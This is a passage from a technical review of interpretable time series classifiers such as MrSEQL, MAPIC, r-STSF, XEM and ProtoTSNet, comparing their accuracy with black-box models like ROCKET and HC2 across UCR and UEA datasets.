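INSHAPE shows which segments of a series it used, but a deep network then turns them into a label. Other classifiers contain no deep network. They describe a series with symbolic words, averages over intervals or summary statistics, and combine these with weights, trees or logical rules. A person can inspect every step, so when these models are hard to understand, it is usually because they have too many steps.

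Researchers disagree about how accurate these models are. Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues wrote in *Understanding Any Time Series Classifier with a Subsequence-based Explainer* (November 2023) that classifiers built on shapelets, the Matrix Profile and SAX words "lag far behind" black boxes in accuracy and stability, particularly on noisy data. They gave a citation but no figures, and used the claim to motivate their own tool for explaining black boxes post hoc. Four years earlier, Le Nguyen, Gsponer and colleagues had reported in *Interpretable Time Series Classification using Linear Models and Multi-resolution Multi-domain Symbolic Representations* that a linear model on symbolic words, now called MrSEQL, was about as accurate as the best ensembles of the time.

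### From numbers to words

SAX (Symbolic Aggregate approXimation) turns a stretch of a series into a short word. It rescales the stretch to zero mean and unit variance, cuts it into pieces of equal length, averages each piece, and replaces each average with a letter for the band it falls in. It sets the band limits so that normally distributed values would fall in each band equally often. With four letters, the limits are 0.6745, 0 and −0.6745, and "a" stands for the highest band.

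Le Nguyen and colleagues give an example with eight values, shown here to two decimal places. It leaves out the rescaling:

| | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 3 | Piece 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 0.32 and 0.74 | 0.91 and 1.02 | −0.04 and 0.12 | −0.53 and 0.00 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.04 | −0.27 |
| Letter | b | a | b | c |

The word is "babc", a rise followed by a fall. Moving the window one step gives "abcc", and another step gives "abcd". A long series becomes a sequence of overlapping words, and anyone can roughly sketch the shape each word represents.

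SFA (Symbolic Fourier Approximation) makes words from frequencies instead. It breaks the stretch into waves, keeps two numbers for each of the slowest waves, and turns each of those numbers into a letter. The range of values each letter covers comes from the training data and depends on the letter's position in the word. In one example, "b" means a value between 0.64 and 1.34 in the third position, but between −0.59 and 1.55 in the fourth.

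Each SFA letter depends on the whole stretch. For example, 1, 0, −1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, −1 contain the same wave a quarter of a cycle apart, but SFA would describe it with the pair (2, 0) in the first and (0, −2) in the second. It is hard to picture a shape from numbers like these.

### MrSEQL: one weight per word

The best window length varies from problem to problem, so MrSEQL uses many. It starts at 16 steps and adds the square root of the series length each time. For a series of 400 steps, that gives 20 window lengths, from 16 to 396. MrSEQL makes both SAX and SFA words at each length.

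MrSEQL can't test every possible word one by one, because a 16-letter word from a four-letter alphabet can take more than four billion forms, and MrSEQL also considers parts of words. Instead, it builds candidate strings one letter at a time. A longer string can never occur more often than the shorter string it extends, which limits how useful any extension can be. When that limit is too low, MrSEQL stops extending the string. Logistic regression then fits one weight to each selected string.

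On GunPoint, the string "db" from 53-step windows has a weight of 0.062, and "bbbbbbaaa" has −0.061. The sign shows which class the string supports. Since "d" is the lowest band, "db" describes a sharp rise. To explain a prediction, a program finds every occurrence of each string and divides the string's weight equally among them, so two occurrences of "db" get 0.031 each. Adding up the shares for all strings produces a heat map of the series.

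The heat maps highlight sensible regions. In GunPoint, these are the start and end of the movement, which ShapeConv's shapelets also highlight. In Coffee, a dataset of spectrographs, they are the regions for caffeine and chlorogenic acid. But the ten largest weights on GunPoint have absolute values between 0.054 and 0.066, so no small group of strings determines the classification, and a reader has to rely on the heat map.

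A more serious limitation is that Le Nguyen and colleagues draw heat maps only for SAX words, because they know of no good way to show SFA words on the original series. Their most accurate model uses both kinds. They report average ranks among eight variants for each type of data. Combining these over all 85 UCR datasets gives 2.35 for the full model and 3.59 for the SAX-only version, a difference of 1.24, which exceeds the Nemenyi threshold of 1.14. Much of MrSEQL's accuracy therefore depends on words that the heat maps leave out. The SAX-only version ranks better only on data from electrical devices, at 1.50 against 2.67.

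The SAX-only version can still do well. Le Nguyen and colleagues recorded ten people making about 60 jumps each, some correct, some with bent legs and some with a stumble on landing. They trained on seven people and tested on the other three. After they cropped the recordings and resampled them to equal length, the SAX-only model labelled 97.2% of the jumps correctly, compared with 95.5% for FCN and 93.3% for ResNet. Its lead over FCN was about three jumps out of roughly 180. A specialist in jump technique found that the heat maps located the stumbles and revealed an unfamiliar difference in the first landing spike.

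### Do these classifiers lag far behind?

Le Nguyen and colleagues compared 22 classifiers on the 85 UCR datasets, taking many of the competitors' accuracies from published results. They report each classifier's mean accuracy relative to the same nearest-neighbour baseline, so subtracting one classifier's figure from another's gives the accuracy gap between them. The two black boxes here are ResNet and HIVE-COTE, the large ensemble that preceded HC2.

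| Model | Patterns it uses | Gap to HIVE-COTE (points) | Gap to ResNet (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MrSEQL | SAX and SFA words, many window lengths | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Shapelet transform | Shapelets from the training data | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| LTS | Learned shapelets | +6.0 | +3.8 |
| SAX-VSM | SAX words, one tuned setting | +10.5 | +8.3 |
| Fast Shapelets | Shapelets found with the help of SAX | +14.0 | +11.8 |

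The judgement of Spinnato and colleagues fits SAX-VSM and Fast Shapelets well, but not MrSEQL. MrSEQL is 0.1 points more accurate than Flat-COTE, an earlier version of HIVE-COTE, and 3.1 points more accurate than FCN. Only the difference from FCN is statistically significant. On the 14 motion datasets, HIVE-COTE is significantly more accurate than MrSEQL, by 1.5 points. Spinnato and colleagues may still be right about noisy data, which this comparison does not test separately.

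Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2021) introduced *MrSQM*, a faster successor to MrSEQL that samples window lengths, word lengths and alphabet sizes at random, with a preference for short windows. It trained and predicted on 112 UCR datasets in 1.5 hours, compared with 10 hours for MrSEQL and 2.5 for ROCKET. Le Nguyen and Ifrim describe its accuracy as comparable to both, but the black boxes HC2 and MultiROCKET+Hydra have since surpassed the original ROCKET's accuracy.

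The Matrix Profile methods are harder to judge. A Matrix Profile records the distance from each subsequence of a series to its closest match elsewhere in the series. Low values indicate repeated patterns, and high values indicate unusual ones. *Matrix Profile-Based Interpretable Time Series Classifier* (Guidotti and D'Onofrio, 2021) uses both kinds of pattern as candidate shapelets for a decision tree called MAPIC. The paper limits the tree to three levels, so a prediction takes at most three comparisons. On ECG200, a dataset of heartbeats, one branch predicts a heart attack if the beat contains one particular jump in the signal but not another.

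MAPIC is probably the easiest of these models to read in full. On 17 UCR datasets, it averages 76% accuracy, the same as a simple nearest-neighbour classifier, while other shapelet trees average 55% to 68%. Guidotti and D'Onofrio did not compare it with a black-box model. On GunPoint, MAPIC scores 91%, while Qu and colleagues report 100% for an ordinary convolutional network.

MAPIC's lead over the other trees is also less impressive than it looks. Guidotti and D'Onofrio required at least 20 training series in every leaf, so a tree needs at least 40 to split at all. Five of the datasets have fewer than 40. On each of these, the four competing trees have identical scores, which suggests that they never split and gave every series the same label. MAPIC does better on all five, so the rule seems to have affected it differently. On the other 12 datasets, its lead over the best competing shapelet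 tree is about 1.4 points, compared with 8 points across all 17.

Guidotti and D’Onofrio also acknowledge that shapelet trees can fail when the classes differ in a global property, such as variance or trend. They add that an expert might find a rule about variance easier to accept.

### r-STSF: a forest over intervals

Interval methods can capture such properties for one part of the series at a time. *Fast, Accurate and Interpretable Time Series Classification Through Randomization* (Cabello, Naghizade and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two appliances. One uses a lot of power between 06:30 and 09:30 and the other uses it later, so a tree can separate them with a rule about average consumption before 09:30. This works because clock time has the same meaning in every series. An event that could happen at any time would be harder to catch with a fixed interval.

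Their classifier, r-STSF, makes a prediction from a forest of such trees:

1. It computes four versions of each series. One consists of autoregressive coefficients, which describe how strongly each value depends on earlier ones.
2. It splits these into intervals at random points and keeps the intervals whose statistics separate the classes well.
3. It summarises each interval with up to nine statistics and puts the results into a common pool.
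4. Each tree draws features from the pool and splits on them at randomly chosen cut-off values, and the trees' predictions are then combined.

Some of the statistics depend on the order of the values. The intervals 1, 5, 2, 6 and 1, 2, 5, 6 have the same mean and standard deviation. If the mean of the whole series is 3, the first interval crosses it three times and the second only once, so their crossing counts differ.

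On the 85 UCR datasets, r-STSF ranked sixth of 14 classifiers, and Cabello and colleagues found no significant difference between it and the leading black boxes. It came first on an average weighted by dataset difficulty. They describe it as the only interpretable classifier in the leading group. They count only the SAX-only version of MrSEQL as interpretable, and they place it below that group. Le Nguyen and colleagues also found that MrSEQL ranked lower without SFA words. HC2 and MultiROCKET+Hydra, which led later tests by Middlehurst and colleagues, would be harder for r-STSF to match.

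The forest's size still makes it hard to read. Each prediction combines one path through every tree, and because the cut-offs are random, no single threshold means much. TSF, an earlier interval forest, addresses this with a curve showing how much the intervals at each point in time helped to separate the classes. The curve describes the forest as a whole, so it does not explain why one patient's recording received its label, and the forest does not use the curve to make predictions.

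Cabello and colleagues call a classifier interpretable if it shows the factors behind a prediction and those factors have a physical meaning. They also count ResNet and FCN as interpretable, so their standard is loose. Average power use before 09:30 clearly meets it, but a statistic computed over a range of autoregressive coefficients meets it much less clearly. r-STSF is an accurate model made of understandable parts, which makes it good evidence that simple features can compete with black boxes, but weaker evidence that a readable model can.

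### XEM: one window behind each prediction

*XEM* (Fauvel, Fromont and colleagues, 2020) explains a large ensemble differently, by showing the user the part of the series that each prediction is based on. It cuts a multivariate series into overlapping windows, classifies each window separately and predicts the class with the highest probability in any window. For example, a series of five steps and a window of two steps give four windows. If the highest probabilities over these windows are 0.95 for class 1, 0.6 for class 2 and 0.7 for class 3, XEM predicts class 1 and shows the window that scored 0.95.

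The classifier processes each window separately, so classifying the highlighted window alone would give the same label. MILLET's time-point scores and INSHAPE's segments do not have this guarantee.

However, XEM is a black box within the window, because it classifies with up to 100 bagged trees, each containing boosted ensembles of further trees. The explanation also covers all channels at once, so a doctor can see when something happened but not which sensor recorded it.

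The windows are often long. Fauvel and colleagues chose among five sizes by cross-validation on the 30 UEA datasets:

| Window size (share of the series) | Number of datasets |
|---|---|
| 20% | 7 |
| 40% | 5 |
| 60% | 4 |
| 80% | 6 |
| 100% | 8 |

On the eight datasets in the last row, the explanation is the entire series, and on Heartbeat it is 80% of the recording. A user could choose a shorter window but would probably lose some accuracy, because switching to the other window sizes lowers it by a relative 9.9% on average.

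XEM has the best average rank of the 11 classifiers tested, 3.0. A random forest on the same kind of windows is second with 3.7. The best black box, MLSTM-FCN, a neural network with recurrent and convolutional layers, is third with 3.8. These differences are far below the roughly 2.8 needed for significance in the Nemenyi test. Across the datasets, XEM is on average 0.5 points more accurate than MLSTM-FCN, with 16 wins, two ties and 12 losses.

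That average combines large differences in both directions. XEM leads by 27.1 points on HandMovementDirection and 24.3 on PEMS-SF, and trails by 30.0 on DuckDuckGeese and 28.2 on EigenWorms. Its win on ERing means very little. XEM scores 20.0% there and nearly all the others score 13.3%, which is worse than guessing, so this early version of the dataset was probably faulty.

XEM shows that a classifier can give window-based explanations without being less accurate than the neural networks of 2020. Fauvel and colleagues did not compare it with ROCKET or HIVE-COTE, so its accuracy gap to the strongest black boxes is unknown. On EigenWorms, XEM scores 52.7%, while ROCKET scored about 91% in the experiments by Małkus and colleagues.

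### Logical rules over summary statistics

Differentiable logic networks replace the arithmetic of a neural network with true-or-false statements. In *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification*, Yue and Jha (2025) applied them to 51 UCR datasets with 100 to 10,000 training series each. They first reduced every series to summary statistics, using either Catch22 or TSFresh, a library that computes more than 750 features. From TSFresh, they kept the 10, 20 or 40 that a random forest ranked highest.

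The network compares each feature with learned thresholds to produce statements such as "the number of peaks is above ten". Logic units then combine these statements in pairs to form rules, using operations such as "and", "or" and "A but not B". Each class gets one point for every true rule connected to it, and the network predicts the class with the most points.

Strict logic has no gradient for a training algorithm to follow, so the network trains with a softened version. Statements take values between 0 and 1, and "A and B" becomes the product of the two values. For example, 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, and this result changes smoothly with either input. After training, the network rounds everything to strict logic, and a program simplifies the resulting formulas.

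Yue and Jha ran every classifier ten times on each dataset. The table shows balanced accuracy with 40 TSFresh features:

| Classifier | Mean of ten runs (%) | Best of ten runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic network | 78.7 | 81.1 |
| Random forest | 79.2 | 80.9 |
| Support vector machine | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Plain neural network | 77.9 | 80.0 |
| Single decision tree | 72.3 | 74.9 |

The logic network ranks first only in the right-hand column, which reports the run with the best test score. Nobody could choose a run this way in practice, and doing so favours classifiers whose results vary a lot between runs. The logic network's mean, the fairer measure, is 0.8 points below the support vector machine's and 6.4 points above the single tree's.

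Black boxes designed for time series do better than any of these. MiniROCKET scores 83.5% and MultiROCKET 85.1%, so the logic network trails MultiROCKET by 4.0 points with its best runs and 6.4 with its mean. Most of this gap comes from the features. Even the support vector machine, which is not constrained to be readable, trails MultiROCKET by 5.6 points on average when it uses the same 40 statistics. Using all of TSFresh does not help much, as it scores 81.0%. Yue and Jha note that their network cannot recover any local ordering or timing lost in the statistics.

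The learned rules can be short. On FreezerRegularTrain, a dataset of freezers' electricity use, one network reaches 99.8% balanced accuracy with eight features. Another, built from TSFresh features, reaches 94.4% with six. These examples are probably simpler than most. With 40 features and up to 14 thresholds for each, a network can start from as many as 560 statements. An average prediction takes about 55,000 elementary logic operations, roughly 60 times as many as a single decision tree needs. A person may have trouble following that many operations, though a computer can do them easily.

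Another supposedly readable network, which uses raw time steps instead of summary statistics, gets worse results. In *Exploring Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Interpretable Time Series Classification*, Barašin, Bertalanič and colleagues (2024) tested networks that learn a curve for every connection, which a person can plot and inspect. On 117 UCR datasets, the best version has a mean F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.70, compared with 0.84 for InceptionTime and 0.85 for HC2. Its score is much closer to the 0.64 of a plain neural network, although Barašin and colleagues call its accuracy "competitive". They demonstrate its readability on series of 15 steps, where each step can have its own recognisable role, which is rarely true of longer recordings.

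## How the gap changes with series length, number of classes and training size

ROCKET is 5.7 points more accurate than ProtoTSNet on average, but the gap ranges from −26.6 points on AtrialFibrillation to +51.9 on EigenWorms. Series length, number of classes, number of channels and number of training series per class are the obvious properties to check when estimating where a particular dataset is likely to fall in that range.

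Małkus and colleagues list these properties alongside every accuracy. The averages below are calculated from their figures, and a positive gap means ProtoTSNet is less accurate. ROCKET completed 26 of the 30 datasets. LITEMVTime, the light convolutional network with post-hoc explanations, completed 29 and is used as a second comparison.

| Datasets with | Number (ROCKET / LITEMVTime) | Mean gap to ROCKET | Median gap to ROCKET | Mean gap to LITEMVTime |
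|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps or more | 6 / 6 | +17.1 | +10.7 | +6.9 |
| Fewer than 1,000 steps | 20 / 23 | +2.2 | +1.9 | +1.9 |
| 10 classes or more | 7 / 10 | +8.0 | +3.5 | +4.8 |
| Fewer than 10 classes | 19 / 19 | +4.8 | +2.6 | +1.9 |
| 10 training series per class or fewer | 7 / 6 | +5.2 | +5.6 | +9.4 |
| More than 10 per class | 19 / 23 | +5.8 | +2.6 | +1.2 |
| 10 channels or more | 9 / 11 | −1.5 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
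| Fewer than 10 channels | 17 / 18 | +9.5 | +6.1 | +4.5 |

The accuracy gap to ROCKET differs most clearly by series length and number of channels. Two datasets, EigenWorms and Handwriting, strongly influence most of the means.

### Long series

ROCKET is ahead on all six datasets with at least 1,000 steps, by a mean of 17.1 points. Excluding EigenWorms lowers the mean to 10.2 points, still well above the 2.2 points on the other 20 datasets. Below 1,000 steps, the gap shows little sign of a trend. Its median is about 1 point on the eight datasets with fewer than 100 steps and about 2.5 points on the twelve with 100 to 999.

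A Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the gaps in the two groups, gives a p-value of about 0.01, or 0.03 without EigenWorms. The cut-off at 1,000 steps is arbitrary, but the rank correlation between length and gap, which uses no cut-off, is 0.41 over all 26 datasets, with a p-value of about 0.04.

The six datasets differ a lot, as these accuracies show:

| Dataset | Steps | Test series | ProtoTSNet (%) | Shapelets (%) | LITEMVTime (%) | ROCKET (%) |
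|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfRegulationSCP2 | 1,152 | 180 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 53.4 | 57.2 |
| Cricket | 1,197 | 72 | 94.4 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| EthanolConcentration | 1,751 | 263 | 29.4 | 75.7 | 26.3 | 44.5 |
| StandWalkJump | 2,500 | 15 | 34.7 | 50.7 | 44.0 | 53.3 |
| MotorImagery | 3,000 | 100 | 52.8 | 51.2 | 51.0 | 58.0 |
| EigenWorms | 17,984 | 131 | 38.9 | No result | 68.9 | 90.8 |

The 18.6-point gap on StandWalkJump amounts to fewer than three test series. On SelfRegulationSCP2 and MotorImagery, which have two classes each, ProtoTSNet does little better than random guessing, and ROCKET is not far ahead. Of the datasets with long series, only EigenWorms and EthanolConcentration have both a large gap and a reasonable number of test series.

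Interpretability cannot be the main reason for ProtoTSNet's low accuracy on EthanolConcentration. The shapelet classifier, which is interpretable by design, beats ROCKET by 31 points, and PETSC's symbolic patterns beat it by 6 points. All five neural networks in the experiment score between 26% and 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four classes, so networks without prototypical parts do poorly too. Małkus and colleagues suggest that global statistics or fine local patterns may matter more on this dataset than the intermediate-length parts ProtoTSNet learns.

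Cross-validation selected a reception parameter of 0.25 for ProtoTSNet on EthanolConcentration, which has three channels. The published formula would then give each encoder ⌊0.25 × 3⌋ = 0 channels, so the code presumably keeps at least one. Channel masking is unlikely to have caused the low score, because the versions with an ordinary encoder receive all three channels and also score low, at 28.6% and 29.4%.

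The shapelet classifier's gap to ROCKET hardly depends on series length. The median gap is 2.8 points on the five long datasets the classifier completed and 2.3 points on the 17 shorter ones that both methods completed. However, the classifier exceeded its computing budget on EigenWorms, so its results leave out the longest series in the archive.

LITEMVTime's mean lead over ProtoTSNet on long series is 6.9 points, but without EigenWorms it is 2.2, about the same as on shorter series. Much of ROCKET's lead on long series may therefore reflect its strength on such data rather than accuracy lost by using prototypes.

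### Why EigenWorms is so hard for ProtoTSNet

EigenWorms records roundworm movements in six channels, and the task is to identify which of five genetic types a worm belongs to. ROCKET's 51.9-point lead over ProtoTSNet is far too large to be due to chance on 131 test series. Several features of ProtoTSNet could contribute to the gap.

Cross-validation selected a reception parameter of 0.25 here too, which gives each encoder ⌊0.25 × 6⌋ = 1 channel. An encoder therefore cannot detect a movement that shows up only in how two channels change together over time. The mixing layer combines the channels later, but only one time step at a time.

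The candidate prototype lengths are also widely spaced. Małkus and colleagues tried 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the series, although their table of selected settings lists 20% for three datasets and never 25%. On EigenWorms, cross-validation selected 1%, which is about 180 steps. The next length, 10%, is about 1,800. If the most useful movement lasts 600 steps, any prototype will be much too short or much too long.

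ProtoTSNet keeps only the best match for each prototype, so it discards much of a long series. With ten prototypes for each of five classes, the 50 best-matching stretches, each 180 steps long, cover at most 9,000 steps, or half of the series. If the worm types differ in how much time they spend on a movement, rather than in whether they make it, ROCKET can measure the difference because it computes the proportion of positive responses, but ProtoTSNet cannot count repeated matches.

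Nobody has tested these explanations one by one, but the ablation study gives a partial answer. All four versions of ProtoTSNet use prototypes, and they perform very differently on EigenWorms:

| Encoder | With pretraining (%) | Without pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped | 38.9 | 32.2 |
| Ordinary | 28.9 | 57.7 |

The best version recovers 18.8 points of the 51.9-point gap, so the prototypes did not cause that part. Interpretability may still have contributed to it, since the ordinary encoder does not provide channel importance scores. Pretraining, which does not affect how readable the model is, matters at least as much here. With the ordinary encoder, leaving out pretraining raises accuracy by 28.8 points.

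The remaining 33 points may not all be a cost of interpretability either. TapNet, a black box, scores only 47.8% on EigenWorms, and MTEX-CNN, which is explained post hoc, scores only 42.0%. An encoder that handles 17,984 time steps poorly will do so whether or not its last stage is interpretable.

### Many classes, and the case of Handwriting

The mean gap is 8.0 points for datasets with ten or more classes and 4.8 points for those with fewer, but this difference depends on two datasets. Without Handwriting, the mean for ten or more classes falls to 2.8 points, and without EigenWorms, the mean for fewer than ten falls to 2.2. The same exclusions lower both means for LITEMVTime to 0.4.

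PhonemeSpectra has the most classes, 39, but a gap of only 3.7 points. Both models do badly on it, with accuracies of 23.9% for ProtoTSNet and 27.6% for ROCKET, which leaves little room for a large gap. When accuracy is near 100%, a small gap can mean several times as many errors. On ArticularyWordRecognition, which has 25 classes, the gap is 2.6 points, but ProtoTSNet makes about ten errors in 300 and ROCKET about two.

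ROCKET has no results for CharacterTrajectories, InsectWingbeat and SpokenArabicDigits, three of the ten datasets with at least ten classes. LITEMVTime leads ProtoTSNet on these by 1.5, 8.6 and 5.6 points, respectively, so the missing results probably wouldn't show another gap as large as the one on Handwriting.

The Handwriting dataset contains wrist movements recorded in three channels, with 26 classes, one for each letter. ProtoTSNet scores 20.2% and ROCKET 59.5%, a difference too large to be due to chance with 850 test series. Other interpretable models also score low on this dataset, with the shapelet classifier at 40.6% and PETSC at 40.2%. In a separate experiment by Wen and colleagues, the shapelet bottleneck trailed the FCN by more than 25 points.

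These results suggest that the 39-point gap splits roughly in half. About 19 points separate ROCKET from the shapelet classifier, and three designs that classify by matching patterns lose about that much or more. The other 20 points separate the shapelet classifier from ProtoTSNet and seem specific to ProtoTSNet's design or training. This is only a rough division, because XCM and MTEX-CNN score about as badly as ProtoTSNet without using prototypes or shapelets.

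The order of strokes may explain part of the shared loss. Different letters can contain similar strokes in a different order, and shapelet models missed this kind of difference in Lee and colleagues' artificial data. On Handwriting, ProtoTSNet's prototypes are half as long as the series (76 of 152 steps), so they can capture some of the order, but each prototype has to match a large part of a letter.

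Handwriting also has only 150 training series, or about six per letter. ProtoTSNet uses ten prototypes per letter, so it has to take 260 prototypes from those 150 series. To be classified correctly, a new writing movement has to closely resemble one of very few examples in the network's internal representation.

But many classes and little training data do not always produce a gap. Libras, a sign-language dataset, has 15 classes with 12 training series per class, and the two models score 90.1% and 90.0% on it. The prototypes for Libras are also half as long as its series.

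### Few training series per class

Seven of the 26 datasets have ten or fewer training series per class, so ProtoTSNet has at least as many prototypes as training series. The mean accuracy gap to ROCKET is 5.2 points on these datasets and 5.8 on the rest, so scarce training data does not seem to widen it.

It does make the accuracy gap much less predictable. The average absolute gap is 17.6 points on these seven datasets and 6.8 on the others. ProtoTSNet leads by 26.6 points on AtrialFibrillation and 16.8 on DuckDuckGeese, while ROCKET leads by 16.3 on ERing, 18.6 on StandWalkJump and 39.3 on Handwriting. Small test sets explain some of this variation. DuckDuckGeese has only 50 test series, and AtrialFibrillation and StandWalkJump have even fewer, but ERing has 270.

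LITEMVTime's mean lead is 9.4 points on the datasets with little training data and 1.2 points on the others. Most of that difference comes from the Handwriting dataset, and without it the 9.4-point lead falls to 2.5. LITEMVTime has no result for DuckDuckGeese, where ProtoTSNet does better than every other method.

### Many channels

ProtoTSNet does about as well as ROCKET on datasets with ten or more channels, where the median gap is 0.2 points, compared with 6.1 points on datasets with fewer channels. The Mann-Whitney test gives a p-value of about 0.01, similar to the result for series length. DuckDuckGeese lowers the mean gap for datasets with many channels, but without it the mean gap is still only about half a point.

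Length and number of channels overlap, because five of the six long datasets have fewer than ten channels. Splitting the datasets by both gives these mean gaps:

| | Fewer than 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps or more |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 channels | +5.3 (12 datasets) | +19.5 (5 datasets) |
| 10 channels or more | −2.3 (8 datasets) | +5.2 (1 dataset) |

Both patterns remain in this table, but the last cell contains only one dataset, MotorImagery. The archive therefore provides almost no evidence of how ProtoTSNet would compare on long recordings with many sensors, which are common in hospitals and factories.

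The channel pattern may arise partly because ROCKET's filters are random, whereas ProtoTSNet can train its encoders and mixing layer to favour the useful channels. The grouped encoder, which Małkus and colleagues designed for data with irrelevant channels, explains little of the pattern. Replacing it with an ordinary encoder and leaving out the pretraining lowers accuracy by an average of 1.1 points on the 12 datasets with at least ten channels and 0.2 points on the other 18, whereas the gap to ROCKET differs by about 11 points between the two groups.

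### How much 26 datasets can establish

The gaps to ROCKET have a standard deviation of 15 points. When a property divides the datasets into groups of seven and 19, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two means is about 14 points. The observed difference between many and few classes is 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about −11 to +17 points. For training series per class, the range is about −14 to +13. These ranges are rough because a few extreme gaps largely determine the standard deviation, but they are wide enough that a substantial effect of either property could easily go unnoticed.

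The evidence for length and channels is stronger than for the other two properties. Both p-values are about 0.04 after Holm's correction for the four properties. But the cut-offs were not fixed before the results were known, the two properties overlap, and both differences are smaller against LITEMVTime. The 26 datasets are also not a random sample of real problems. For example, SelfRegulationSCP1 and SelfRegulationSCP2 come from similar brain-signal experiments.

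The results show that ProtoTSNet, as trained here, loses a lot of accuracy on EigenWorms and Handwriting. They also give reason to expect a larger gap to ROCKET on long series with few channels. They cannot support a rule such as "the gap grows by one point for every five classes", and any estimate of the gap for a new dataset would have a very wide margin of error.

### MILLET: the same backbone on small, large and unbalanced datasets

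Early and colleagues also divided their 85 UCR datasets into groups of roughly equal size, first by series length and then by training size. Within each group, they compared the average balanced-accuracy ranks of InceptionTime with conjunctive pooling, plain InceptionTime, HC2 and MultiROCKET+Hydra.

The results varied little with series length. MILLET keeps InceptionTime's encoder and scores every time point, so this fits the idea that the length effect in ProtoTSNet comes from its encoder or its pattern matching. But the longest series in these 85 UCR datasets has 2,709 steps, so the comparison cannot rule out a problem at the 18,000 steps of EigenWorms.

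Training size made more difference. MILLET ranked below plain InceptionTime on the smaller training sets and did particularly well on the larger ones. Conjunctive pooling gives the network more freedom than average pooling, and so more room to overfit, which makes this result consistent with the argument of Dziugaite and colleagues that scarce data can favour a restricted model. Early and colleagues report this pattern as ranks, which do not show how many points of accuracy MILLET loses on small datasets.

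To find unbalanced datasets, they measured how evenly the test series are spread over the classes:

balance = −(1 / log c) · Σ (cᵢ / n) log(cᵢ / n)

Here c is the number of classes, cᵢ is the number of series in class i, and n is the total number of series. The value is 1 when all classes have the same size and approaches 0 when nearly all the series belong to one class. They counted a dataset as unbalanced if its value was below 0.9, which with two classes means the larger class has more than about 68% of the series.

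Thirteen datasets met this condition. MILLET beat plain InceptionTime on balanced accuracy on eight of them, and beat HC2 and MultiROCKET+Hydra on nine each. Early and colleagues conclude that MILLET is more robust to imbalance, possibly because it has to make a prediction for each time point. The evidence for this is weak. Flipping a coin for each dataset would produce a split of nine to four or more, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. MILLET also does at least as well as plain InceptionTime on 48 of all 85 datasets (56%), which is close to its eight out of 13 (62%) on the imbalanced ones.

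### How far the encoder can see

A convolutional encoder can use only a limited stretch of the series around each time point, which plausibly lowers its accuracy on long series. Built-in explanations can make this limit harder to remove. Rehman and Mondal decided against a transformer encoder for SEA-Net partly because it could use the whole series at every time point, so a high score at one point would be weaker evidence that the cause lies nearby. They also rejected it because its computation grows with the square of the series length.

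Some of their WebTraffic results suggest that a shorter reach might lower accuracy. Cutting the small SEA-Net from four blocks of layers to two reduces the reach of each time point from 667 steps to 139. The two-block version scored 84.6% in a single run, compared with the standard model's average of 93.1%. It also has about half as many parameters, so the shorter reach is not the only possible explanation.

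Rehman and Mondal also tried to extend the encoder's reach by running it on copies of the series shortened by factors of 2, 4 and 8, then combining the results. The three versions scored between 69.6% and 83.2%, making this the weakest type of encoder they built. WebTraffic may be a poor test of the idea, because most of its disturbances last at most 288 steps and already fit within the standard model's reach.

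On the UCR archive, Rehman and Mondal report that SEA-Net does not fall further behind MILLET on long series, small training sets or unbalanced classes. This comparison is about the accuracy lost by using a small encoder, not the gap to a black box. Their conclusion about length is based on average ranks, but the accuracy gap is wider on long series. Retrained MILLET is on average 7.6 points more accurate than the small SEA-Net on the seven datasets with at least 1,000 steps, compared with about 1.4 points on the other 77 datasets with results for both.

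Mallat, InlineSkate and CinCECGTorso account for most of the difference on long series. On Mallat, SEA-Net matches retrained MILLET once it has an extra branch that looks only at nearby steps, so the main problem there cannot be how far across the series SEA-Net can look. The same branch helps much less on the other two datasets. On InlineSkate, which has 1,882 steps, it raises accuracy by only 3.3 points and leaves SEA-Net about 11 points behind.

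## Why interpretable models sometimes win

Małkus and colleagues ran eight classifiers, three of them ante-hoc, on 30 datasets from the UEA archive. An ante-hoc model came first outright on five datasets, compared with the 11 or so expected if all eight classifiers were equally accurate. The five wins are therefore not evidence of a general advantage, but two of them are by margins far too large to be chance.

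ROCKET is the best of the other five classifiers on all five datasets. The lead in this table is the accuracy gap with its sign reversed, so a positive number means the ante-hoc model is more accurate.

| Dataset | Best ante-hoc model (%) | ROCKET (%) | Lead (points) | Test series | Standard error of the lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EthanolConcentration | 75.7 (shapelets) | 44.5 | 31.2 | 263 | 4.0 |
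| DuckDuckGeese | 68.8 (ProtoTSNet) | 52.0 | 16.8 | 50 | 9.6 |
| PEMS-SF | 95.6 (shapelets) | 83.2 | 12.4 | 173 | 3.2 |
| HandMovementDirection | 53.0 (ProtoTSNet) | 51.4 | 1.6 | 74 | 8.2 |
| LSST | 64.1 (shapelets) | 63.7 | 0.4 | 2,466 | 1.4 |

### Which wins are larger than chance

The standard error estimates how much a lead would vary if the test set contained different series of the same kind. For two accuracies p₁ and p₂ on n test series, treated as independent single runs, it is

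SE = sqrt( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

For DuckDuckGeese, the standard error of the lead is sqrt(0.688 × 0.312/50 + 0.520 × 0.480/50) = 0.096, or 9.6 points. The lead of 16.8 points is 1.7 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to +36 points. That is just short of the roughly two standard errors usually needed for statistical significance.

The formula probably overstates the error here. Both models classified the same 50 recordings, and if they tend to fail on the same ones, the difference between their scores varies less than the formula assumes. ProtoTSNet's score also appears to be an average over several runs, since 68.8% of 50 is 34.4 recordings, which no single run can produce. Averaging reduces the variation from training, but not the variation from which 50 recordings are in the test set. DuckDuckGeese is also ProtoTSNet's best result against ROCKET apart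 from AtrialFibrillation, and the most favourable results among 26 comparisons are usually partly due to luck.

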